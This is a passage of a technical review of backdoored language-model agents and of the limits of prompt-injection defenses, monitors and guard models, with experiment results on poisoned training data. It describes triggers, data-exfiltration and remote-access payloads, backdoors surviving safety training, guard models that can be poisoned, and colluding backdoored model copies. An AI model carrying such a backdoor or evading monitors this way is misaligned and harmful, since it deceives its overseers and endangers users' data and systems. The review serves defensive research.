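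A backdoor in the planner breaks the design, because the planner has the tools and reads the user's request, and the design protects it only from text that strangers wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' guiding principle is also limited to untrusted input, which must not be able to trigger a consequential action once an agent has taken it in. The principle doesn't cover a backdoor triggered by the name of the payments repository, because that name isn't untrusted input.

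The planner and the quarantined model often run on the same weights. Costa and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o for both. This is fine against prompt injection, because the defense relies on keeping the two contexts separate. But if the shared weights contain a backdoor, both the quarantined model and the planner are compromised.

Separating the contexts still has some value if the trigger is a rare string that the attacker has to plant in a web page, because only the quarantined copy reads it, and that copy has no tools. But the planner reads the developer's request directly, so a trigger there would reach it.

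Two backdoored copies could also cooperate. Designers let the planner see a yes-or-no answer about untrusted text because one bit is too small to hold an injected instruction. But a backdoor's instruction is already in the weights, so it needs only a signal. The quarantined copy could recognize a planted string and answer "yes" where a clean model would answer "no", and the planner could act on that answer when some other feature of the task is also present. An attacker would have to train both halves of this behavior, and none of the proofs discussed here covers it. The possibility is still a reason to doubt that limiting an answer's size, which works well against injected text, works equally well against triggers.

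The planner can also write plans that leak. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan sends a stranger the number 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so they pass a label check, but a dishonest answer can reveal one bit of the user's notes. Dongol modeled this on the normal mode of CaMeL, a system in which the planner writes a program and an interpreter tracks the labels of its data. Dongol doesn't model CaMeL's stricter mode, which its designers intended to close this leak.

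In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a subtler leak in CaMeL. A program can set a variable to true, then change it to false only in a branch that depends on a secret. When the branch doesn't run, CaMeL leaves the variable labeled public, although its value reveals the secret. An injection attacker would have trouble exploiting this because the planner writes the program before the system reads the attacker's text, but a backdoored planner could write such a program itself.

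The simplest way to keep the pattern's benefit is to use different weights for the two roles. A company could let a cheap downloaded checkpoint read documents and reserve planning for a model with better provenance. That puts the riskier model in the role where the proofs don't assume the model is trustworthy. Using separate models wouldn't help if both had learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned web pages.

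### A fence that rises on untrusted text

Dongol's main contribution is a framework called PlanTERS, short for "plan-then-execute relative security". A trusted planner fixes the plan in advance, and a language model carries out the steps that need one, such as summarizing an email. A monitor in the harness allows or denies each tool call.

The difficulty is to define what counts as a leak. A useful assistant discloses some private data on purpose, for instance when it sends the user's calendar to someone who asks for a meeting. Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the attacker couldn't also learn from the reference agent. Slightly simplified, for any two values σ₁ and σ₂ of the user's secrets:

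$$
\text{agent lets the attacker tell } \sigma_1 \text{ from } \sigma_2
\;\Longrightarrow\;
\text{reference lets the attacker tell } \sigma_1 \text{ from } \sigma_2
$$

The attacker may send different messages to the assistant and the reference agent. If an injected email makes the assistant send the calendar, that isn't a leak, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent send it too. If the injection also makes the assistant send a password reset code, that is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

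The fence is a monitor that removes tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. In Dongol's basic example, an agent looks up Alice's account number and then summarizes an email. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. With a fence, the agent loses the tool for fetching pages as soon as it reads the email, so the monitor denies the injected call.

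Dongol proved that a fence makes every possible plan relatively secure, and checked the proof in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The theorem has these conditions:

- The fence removes every tool that an injected instruction could call, and no later trusted input gives any of them back.
- Each injection causes a single tool call, rather than running a whole program.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It can't decide whether to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's replies.
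- The run is finite. For an agent that runs forever, the theorem also requires that the model can't go on obeying injections forever.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing, and the comparison covers only runs in which equally many messages reach the attacker between one untrusted read and the next.

Dongol also assumes that trusted software executes the plan, that every call goes through the monitor, and that the attacker can't see denials. He excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes, which rules out a typical coding agent, including the one in the payments repository.

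Suppose we set that aside and give the payments agent a fence anyway. Like the Willison and Bista rule, the fence assumes that an agent is safe until it reads outside text, so it isn't yet restricting the agent when the backdoor activates and the monitor allows the key to be sent out. If the agent opens a public web page ten minutes later, the fence takes effect, but the key has already leaked.

Dongol's formal definitions contain the same assumption. They allow the language model to depart from the plan only by following an item in its context, which holds only the untrusted text it has read so far. By definition, then, the model cannot depart from the plan before it first reads untrusted text.

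Dongol lets the plan raise a fence explicitly and shows how much its position matters. If the agent reads the hostile email, then a secret, and then raises the fence, an injected call can get out before the fence is up. The fence is safe for every injection of a single call only if it goes up before the first untrusted read. By the same reasoning, a fence against a backdoor would have to go up before the model's first step, making it a fixed limit on what the agent may ever do.

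The fence does help against a trigger the attacker plants in outside text. The agent has to read that text before the backdoor can activate, and by then the monitor has removed the dangerous tools. Even in this case, the theorem doesn't strictly apply if the backdoor waits until a secret is present or changes its approach after a refusal, both of which an attacker would naturally want.

The reference agent follows the same plan as the real one, so if a backdoored planner writes a plan that sends the cloud key to the attacker, both agents send it and the real agent counts as relatively secure. The definition still does what Dongol designed it to do, which is to measure what an injection adds to a trusted plan. He places the planner's correctness out of scope. He also offers a separate bound on how much the plan itself may disclose, which an operator could check. But someone has to set that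 bound without relying on the planner.

### Approving a tool and approving a call

Some monitors ask the user for approval instead of checking what the agent has read. Dongol compares two ways of doing this. In both, an agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it.

With tool approval, Alice's consent permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. An injected instruction can use up that approval by sending her private data first, so Alice's own reply never goes out. With call approval, she approves the exact arguments, and the monitor allows only that message. Dongol proves that call approval is relatively secure against every injection that uses the sending tool, provided the model doesn't obey injections forever.

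Call approval still leaks a small amount of information through timing. If the injected message is identical to the approved reply, it goes out one step early, so an attacker who can observe the timing learns that the private data and the reply were the same.

Both kinds of approval apply to trusted contexts as well as untrusted ones, so they are more useful against a backdoor than a fence is. Tool approval still fails as it did before. If the developer approves "the next network request" so the agent can download a library, a backdoored model can use that approval to send the key instead. Call approval prevents this substitution.

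Requiring approval for exact calls can't ensure that the approved calls are harmless. In Dongol's example, Alice's reply is a trusted input, but in a coding agent the model usually proposes the command and the developer approves or rejects it. A backdoored model can propose a command that looks like a normal repair step. If the command downloads a script, the developer has approved only an address, and the attacker can later change what is there. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Approving exact calls requires more reading than approving tools, so it probably makes that problem worse.

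### Proofs that allow a hostile planner

Some proofs don't assume an honest planner, because they cover every action the planner could propose. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), the agent starts in a safe state, and a separate checker admits an action only if it is consistent with the safety rules. By induction, every later state is safe, even if an adversarial model chose all the actions. The proof requires that the model have no access to the checker, and the paper assumes that the model's proposals can be translated into formal logic. Security in *CONTINUITY* (2026) similarly doesn't depend on the planner working correctly, because a proposed action is only data until a fixed verifier accepts it.

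*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a programming language as the checker. The agent writes programs in Haskell, whose types record what effects a program can have on the outside world. The developer specifies a type, and the harness runs only programs that match it. In one example, an agent may add entries to a bibliography only if they come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The file-writing function accepts only values of a "trusted" type, which the model can get only by fetching an entry from DBLP. The guarantee covers all programs that pass the check, including any that a backdoored model writes.

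In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that the cloud-hosted model behind the agent may be hostile, describing it as "potentially byzantine, including a fully cooperating attacker". They trust the Scala compiler, a library that controls access to files and networks, the software that runs the checked code, and optionally a small local model that processes secret text. This is almost the reverse of the dual-model pattern, where the planner is trusted and the model that reads sensitive material is not.

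In their design, secret data arrives in a sealed wrapper. The planner's code can apply a function to the contents only if the function has no side effects, and the result stays sealed. If the payments agent received the cloud key this way, a backdoored planner could compute with it but couldn't read it or send it out. This also solves most of the encoding problem in FIDES, since a planner that hasn't read the key can't encode it in its later actions.

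Odersky and colleagues go too far when they argue that any harmful injection must either send private data somewhere unauthorized or use a permission the agent wasn't given. For example, an agent fixing a bug in a payments repository needs permission to change the code. A backdoored model could use that permission to add a security flaw without sending out any private data or exceeding the agent's permissions.

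Garby and colleagues show most precisely what such a proof can and can't guarantee. They define a small programming language called LLMbda, in which every value has a label and a program can query a model and run the code it returns. Their main theorem is a form of noninterference, which means that changing the secret inputs can't change the public outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The model appears in the theorem only as a probability distribution over replies, and a backdoored model is just a different distribution, so the theorem still holds. A hostile planner could leak a little information by making a program run forever for some values of a secret, but it couldn't copy a labeled secret into a public message.

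LLMbda also has a command called "endorse", which relabels untrusted data as trusted. Some tasks need it, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file. Garby and colleagues let their test agent's planner use the command, and point out that nothing stops a planner from using it too freely. They find it somewhat reassuring that the planner writes its endorsements before it reads any untrusted data, but this is relevant only to injections, not to a backdoor. Removing the command reduced completed banking tasks from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model, and from 31 to 26 with another. The secrecy guarantee holds with or without the command.

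Garby and colleagues conclude that even a fully compromised model must comply with the policy if the plan contains no endorsements. This is true, but the policy may allow actions the user would not want. Suppose the tool for sending money accepts only trusted account numbers. It would reject a number from a stranger's email as untrusted. But code that the model writes in response to a trusted request is trusted, including any numbers in it. A backdoored planner that had memorized the attacker's account number could write it into the plan, and the tool would accept it.

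## Experiments on trained defenses and text filters

Many common defenses against prompt injection rely on a model's judgment rather than on fixed rules in the harness. Developers train the agent's model to ignore planted instructions, word its prompt more carefully, or have a second model screen the text. An attacker who has shaped the weights may have shaped that judgment too, and a few research groups have tested how well the defenses still work in that case.

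### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. It proposes training the model to rank instructions by source and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. Developer instructions rank above user instructions, which rank above text that a tool returns. OpenAI is still improving this training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used a new training set to raise GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%.

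Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than training. Microsoft described its technique, Spotlighting, in July 2025. The harness puts random markers around outside text, inserts a special character between the words, or encodes the text. The system prompt then tells the model not to obey anything marked this way. The technique helps only as far as the model follows the system prompt.

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) combined reserved markers with training in *StruQ*. Their front end puts the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate parts of the prompt, divided by reserved markers, and deletes those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. They also added a second instruction to the data part of ordinary instruction examples and trained the model to make the answer to the first instruction more likely.

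SecAlign, from Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, also trains the model away from the wrong answer. In one of their examples, the developer asks for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and the data ends with a planted question about whether dinosaurs exist. The good answer is the function, and the bad answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Training minimizes this loss:

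$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\bigr), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)
$$

*x* is the prompt with the planted instruction, *y_w* is the good answer and *y_l* is the bad one. π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. *g* therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. β is a scaling constant, and σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad answer less likely, relative to the starting model.

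In the original tests on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest attack, which uses a computer search to find effective wording, succeeded in 97% of trials without a defense, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) has since reported attacks that break fine-tuned defenses like these, so prompt injection can succeed more often than those figures show.

Both teams assume that the starting model can be trusted. The StruQ threat model lists the model's provider as a trusted party. The SecAlign attacker can read all the weights but can change only the data in the prompt. The assumption matters because every *x* in the training set contains an ordinary planted instruction, so the loss doesn't measure how the model responds to a trigger the developer doesn't know about.

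*Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a later version of the recipe, depends even more on the starting model because that model also generates the good and bad answers used for training. If the trigger is a common phrase that appears in the training questions, a backdoored model could include its payload in the answers marked as good.

### Defense training on a backdoored model

Sizhe Chen led the work on both StruQ and SecAlign. A separate group, led by Yulin Chen, tested the two methods on models that already had the backdoor that makes a model obey any text surrounded by a certain marker. This second group fine-tuned three open base models, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, each on 100,000 instruction examples, 2% of which were poisoned. The poisoned examples contained only harmless instructions.

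The researchers then acted as the developer and trained the models with StruQ or SecAlign on about 20,000 more examples. Finally, they tested five ordinary kinds of injection and the marked kind on four tasks. The planted instruction told the model to output a phishing address, advertise Amazon, answer an unrelated question, or reveal a password that the system prompt had told it to keep secret. The table gives attack success rates after SecAlign training, in percent, with the most successful ordinary injection first and the backdoor second.

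| Task | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing address | 0.4 / 97.8 | 0.4 / 97.8 | 0.0 / 98.2 |
| Advertisement | 1.8 / 100 | 1.8 / 50.0 | 1.4 / 100 |
| Unrelated question | 0.0 / 99.4 | 0.6 / 98.1 | 0.0 / 90.0 |
| Secret password | 9.6 / 60.6 | 55.8 / 63.5 | 11.5 / 59.1 |

On the phishing task, the success rate of the ordinary attacks that had worked best against each undefended model fell to 0%, but the models followed the instruction in about 98% of trials when the marker surrounded it. With StruQ, the backdoor still succeeded in at least 92.5% of trials on the first three tasks.

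The ordinary injections were apparently tested on the same backdoored models. If so, a developer who tested one of these models with known injections would see excellent results and conclude that the defense worked. General ability tests wouldn't raise suspicion either, since the backdoor lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, by at most half a point.

On Mistral, the backdoor succeeded only half the time on the advertisement task. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because some of the SecAlign training examples resembled requests for advertisements. On the password task, ordinary injections already worked on Mistral in over half of trials, so the backdoor added little, whereas it added about 50 percentage points on the other two models.

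Chen and colleagues also tried three defenses that only change the prompt: repeating the user's request after the data, warning the model about attacks, and telling it to ignore instructions in the data. With each of them, the backdoor succeeded in every phishing trial. The last defense even raised the success rate of the simplest ordinary injection from 26% to 71% on Llama3-8B. Mentioning instructions may have drawn the model's attention to them.

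When the researchers cut the poison rate to 0.1%, or 100 examples, the backdoor succeeded on Qwen2-7B in about 70% of phishing trials, and StruQ training reduced that to about 7%. At 0.5%, the backdoor was as strong as at 2%. Defense training can therefore disrupt a backdoor that the model has learned poorly, but a developer cannot know how well an unknown attacker has trained one into the model.

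Fine-mixing, one method tested for removing the backdoor, replaces some of the suspect model's weights with those of the clean base model, then fine-tunes the result on clean data. On the phishing task, it reduced the attack success rate to 0% for Llama3-8B, 37% for Mistral-7B and 71% for Qwen2-7B. On the advertisement task, the rates after fine-mixing were 50%, 91% and 92%, in the same order. Fine-mixing also needs a clean base model, which a company wouldn't have if the attacker had poisoned the pretraining data.

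Filtering the training data looked no more promising. One filter discards examples with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The poisoned examples had lower perplexity on average than the clean ones (1.28 against 1.53 for Qwen2-7B), because each repeated the user's instruction. Another filter looks for words whose removal greatly lowers a text's perplexity, but removing the trigger lowered it only from 1.28 to 1.22. Chen and colleagues designed their examples to get past such filters. A filter that searched for repeated instructions might catch them, at least until the attacker changed the design.

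This is good evidence that instruction ranking can fail completely on a model with a well-learned backdoor. The evidence comes from small models that generated text without tools. The researchers also tested only the case where the developer applies the defense after the poisoning. An attacker who alters a finished checkpoint acts after the defense training and would probably succeed more easily.

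The trigger also had to appear in the text, next to an explicit instruction, so a classifier that screens incoming documents might have caught some of these attacks. Chen and colleagues didn't test one. The payments backdoor described earlier involves no such instruction, because the repository's name activates it. Ranking instructions can't help there, since the only instruction in the context comes from the developer, who is entitled to give it.

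### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Companies that download a model usually train it further on their own data, which might overwrite a backdoor even if nobody is looking for one. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues planted backdoors that made models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters misclassify text containing a certain word. Training the models on ordinary web text for 500 steps, compared with 400,000 in their original training, removed the backdoors regardless of how long the attacker had trained them in.

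A year later, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) became the standard reference for the opposite finding, that a backdoor can persist through safety training.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, repeated the test with agents on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service with tools, and WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. The payload sent the user's data to an outside server. After planting the backdoor, they fine-tuned the agents on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded in over 90% of τ-Bench trials and all WebArena trials, while the agents got better at their intended tasks.

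The backdoor had a strong start because half of the τ-Bench training examples and a quarter of the WebArena ones were poisoned. The clean τ-Bench training also used updates only a tenth the size of those that had planted the backdoor. But a shorter run with full-sized updates to a small set of added weights left the success rate at 100%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results, also failed to stop the attack. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded an agent with a 5% poison rate for completing 200 clean customer-service tasks. Over three rounds, its task success rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent never lost reward for the harmful action. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and then finished the task would still have earned the full reward.

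Kandpal's group may have gotten such a different result because of how they planted the backdoor. Their attack penalized large changes to the original weights, so the backdoor may have been shallow and easy to undo. It also affected only one narrow classification task. Model size can't explain the difference, because the sizes overlap. Later training can remove some backdoors, but a company that can't test for the trigger won't know whether training has removed the one in its model.

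Unplanned triggers can partly survive retraining too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which is known to make models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The malicious answers almost disappeared from standard tests, and only 0.41% of answers were still malicious when the prompt asked for them to be formatted as Python code.

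Mixing benign examples with insecure code in a single training run worked much worse. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o again looked fine on standard tests, but 22% of its answers to the code-formatted prompts were malicious, so the benign examples had mostly taught it which kinds of prompts to behave well on.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make a backdoor work. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned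 Michael, and never otherwise.

Extra training time doesn't explain this, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned set, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, and the model associates the odd behavior with the task, which is the more prominent feature. The clean examples show the same task without the behavior, which leaves the name as the explanation. Their simple statistical model expresses this as:

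$$
L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}
$$

*L* is the share of the hidden behavior that appears when the trigger is present. *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to tie the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an *L* of about 0.03, and adding the 100,000 clean lists raises it to 0.76. They chose those values for illustration, so the close match with the experiment isn't independent evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why one of their models learned the backdoor from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000.

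Other results fit the explanation. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect, as did replacing the clean lists with general instruction data. The effect also occurred with harmful behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, under a system prompt that asked it to cheat. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, and mixing in clean examples raised this to 15.7%.

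Fine-tuning a test model on a downloaded dataset may therefore fail to reveal a backdoor. If a company finds nothing wrong and then combines the dataset with its own clean data, training on the combination could produce a working backdoor that neither part would have produced alone. Testing the final model is safer than testing each dataset, but the test would still have to include the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data in the same training run, so they haven't shown that clean training after poisoning strengthens a backdoor. They worked with small models and didn't test agents that run commands. They suggest removing features that identify a dataset's source, such as unusual templates, before combining datasets, but they haven't tested this.

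### Filters that read the text

Many companies also put a classifier in front of the agent. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for example, is trained on known injection techniques and flags incoming text that resembles them. The developer's request in the payments example is identical whether the agent's model is clean or backdoored, so a classifier that sees only the text must classify it the same way in both cases. If it lets the request through, it misses the backdoor, and if it blocks the request, the company can't use even a clean agent on that repository. Training the classifier on more injections won't help, because the connection between the repository's name and the harmful action exists only in the agent's weights.

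Boisvert and colleagues' experiments show how much hostile wording affects the detection of poisoned training examples. The researchers tested four guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, on two sets of poisoned examples. In one set, the trigger was harmless-looking text, such as a privacy notice. In the other, the attacker had planted explicit instructions on a web page or in a tool's output, and a model collecting training data had obeyed them. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned examples caught, then the percentage of clean examples wrongly flagged.

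| Guard model | Web, harmless-looking trigger | Web, planted instructions | Customer service, harmless-looking trigger | Customer service, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 69.3 / 0 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

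AprielGuard caught most of the web examples that contained planted instructions, but almost none of those with a harmless-looking trigger. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card numbers. Even AprielGuard's best result would have left roughly 380 of 1,242 poisoned examples in the training set. In the harmless-looking version of the web attack, the backdoor began to have some effect at 225 examples and worked almost every time at 454.

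Every poisoned example contained the harmful tool call as well as the trigger, but the guard models mostly missed the call too. Boisvert and colleagues argue that an action rarely looks malicious on its own, because agents often have good reasons to send customer data somewhere. A guard would need to compare the action with the user's request and everything that had happened since.

Guards did little better while the agents were running. Boisvert and colleagues had Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall check both what the agent read and what it did, and stop the task if either looked dangerous. On τ-Bench, the larger of the two main test models still leaked data in every triggered trial. On WebArena, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 94% in one experiment and from 92% to 85% in another. But the researchers had set the guards to detect threats such as jailbreaks, harmful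 content and insecure code, not specifically data going to an unknown server. The results are therefore stronger evidence against off-the-shelf settings than against monitoring an agent's actions in general.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested Watch the Weights, a defense that uses information a text filter lacks. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to find the main directions in which training changed them, then flags inputs that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every triggered task, but also flagged 97% of clean τ-Bench tasks and all the clean WebArena tasks. The perfect detection rate means little because the detector flagged nearly everything. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the examples they used to define normal behavior, which differed too much from the test tasks. Scanners that examine a model before deployment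 avoid constant alarms but have other problems.

An attacker who can poison an agent's model could also poison a guard model, training it to approve anything that contains a certain phrase. The attacker wouldn't need to plant the phrase in a document, because a backdoored agent could write it in the output that the guard reads. Boisvert and colleagues tested only standard guard models, so this attack is inferred from how guards work, not from an experiment. As with the planner and the quarantined model, if a company builds its agent and its guard from one downloaded checkpoint, tampering with that checkpoint could compromise both. Using a guard from a different source makes that less likely, but the company then has a second set of weights to verify.

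## Experiments with backdoored agents

Chen and colleagues' backdoored models only wrote text, and Boisvert and colleagues' agents worked on customer-service simulations and test websites. In October and November 2026, three groups studied backdoors whose payload is a shell command, like the one that sends out the cloud key in the payments example. One group's attacker publishes text on the web, another's fine-tunes a model and releases it, and the third's edits a few neurons in a finished checkpoint.

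### Poisoned web text

In Hu and colleagues' study, the attacker can only add documents to the web text that a developer collects for pretraining. To test the attack from end to end, the researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each one on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. They trained them on example commands and conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers about safety, and finally with reinforcement learning on shell tasks.

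The experiments used two triggers: the ordinary one described earlier (a file path containing an AI company's name) and a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant. The ordinary trigger worked as well on new paths as on those in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned the general pattern.

Clean training made the backdoor stronger. Right after pretraining, when the largest models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation with a user, they produced the payload on an average of 30% of prompts containing the ordinary trigger. This rose to 92% after the first clean stage and stayed between 91% and 93% through the next two stages. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate the backdoor.

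These percentages count any success in 32 tries. The researchers had each model answer about 1,000 prompts 32 times each, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one of its answers contained the payload. If *p_i* is the chance that a single answer to prompt *i* contains the payload, and *N* is the number of prompts, then the expected rates are:

$$
\text{single-try rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad
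\text{32-try rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,1-(1-p_i)^{32}\,\bigr]
$$

The table gives both rates, in percent, after all the clean training. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
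| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try rate because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That makes sense when the trigger is a file path that a company's employees use every day. The single-try rate of 1.8% is more informative when the trigger is a planted string that an agent reads once on a web page.

Repetition also helps the attacker less than the 1.8% success rate per try would suggest. With 32 tries each, only 10.5% of prompts produced the payload at least once. If every prompt had the same chance per try, about 44% would have, so the successes must cluster on a minority of prompts.

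Both triggers worked better in larger models, and the researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, though they acknowledge that they couldn't afford to check. Size clearly matters, but so do factors that the experiment didn't isolate. The trend covers only three sizes, and the results varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the 32-try rate ranged from 24% to 84%. One extra run at that size, with a smaller corpus and a quarter of the poison rate, reached 21% with the rare string, more than any of the three main runs.

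Much smaller amounts of poisoned data had little effect. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of rare-string prompts, and in 0.07% of single tries. With 250 documents, which were enough in the Anthropic experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, none of five runs produced it after clean training. Getting an agent to run a particular command seems to take more poisoned documents than simpler backdoors do.

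The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered. For the ordinary trigger in the largest model, the 32-try rate was only 3.2% when the documents imitated conversations with an agent, but 92.7% when they used ordinary prose to present the link between trigger and command as a fact. The prose is harder for data filters to catch because it has no distinctive format to search for.

The backdoored models almost never produced the payload without a trigger. They never produced it on 300 ordinary shell requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries when the string was removed from the rare-string tasks. Models trained without poisoned data never produced it. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models also scored nearly the same as a clean one on general benchmarks (58.5% versus 58.3%).

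However, the researchers did not test the ordinary trigger's requests without the trigger. Those requests ask the agent to set up software or machines, and downloading and running a script is a natural way to do that. A poisoned model might respond to some of them with the attacker's command even if the path named a different company. The rare-string tasks, by contrast, excluded downloads and installations. The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% therefore reflects the kind of request as well as the kind of trigger. Separating the two effects would require testing both triggers on both sets of requests.

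Hu and colleagues also did not run the commands. They counted an attack as successful if the payload appeared in the model's answer. Using an AI judge, they estimated that 98.5% of the ordinary-trigger payloads and 93.7% of the rare-string payloads would have worked if pasted into a shell.

### Fine-tuned models in real coding harnesses

Few companies pretrain their own models, but many download a checkpoint or a dataset. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security post from November 12, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. The post shares three authors with *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which reports the most realistic of the three experiments.

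The attacker in these experiments fine-tunes an open model and publishes the checkpoint, then has no further control over it, but knows the popular harnesses in detail. Anyone can see the instructions and tool formats of even a proprietary harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, by connecting it to a model on their own computer. A company therefore can't count on an attacker not knowing how its agent formats commands.

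The researchers backdoored two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, both small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They prepared the training examples for Claude Code. The trigger was a rare keyword, which the agent encountered in a file's name or contents. Of the three payloads they tested, one deleted the files the agent was working on, one leaked the user's later shell commands, and one opened the machine to a remote connection.

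In these experiments, the harness actually ran the commands, and an attack counted as successful only if the payload had its intended effect. The agents worked on harmless tasks, such as summarizing a project's documentation, in five open-source repositories that weren't in the training data. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the two model sizes and two poison rates. Syros and colleagues express the poison rate relative to the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share of the whole training set was somewhat lower.

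| Payload | 4 billion, 25% poison | 4 billion, 50% poison | 9 billion, 25% poison | 9 billion, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files | 63.4 | 84.4 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| Leaks commands | 32.7 | 94.8 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| Opens remote access | 44.3 | 89.7 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

On tasks similar to the training data, every backdoor succeeded at least 86% of the time, even at the lower poison rate. In unfamiliar repositories, the models didn't always attack. At the lower rate, the smaller model never attacked in one repository, whichever payload it had learned, and attacked at least 90% of the time in another. Even a tester who knew the keyword could have concluded that the model was safe after trying it only in the first of these repositories.

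These poison rates are much higher than the 0.1% in the pretraining experiment or the 2% that Chen and colleagues used. An attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process can use rates this high, but one who slips a few examples into another company's dataset can't. The experiment is therefore better evidence about poisoned checkpoints than about poisoned datasets.

Fine-tuning on the poisoned examples also made the models worse at coding, so the researchers gave them a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The next table follows the models with the command-leaking payload. The benchmark scores are average rewards in percent on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix real bugs reported on GitHub.

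| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, clean | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4 billion, backdoored | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| 4 billion, after repair | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9 billion, clean | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9 billion, backdoored | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
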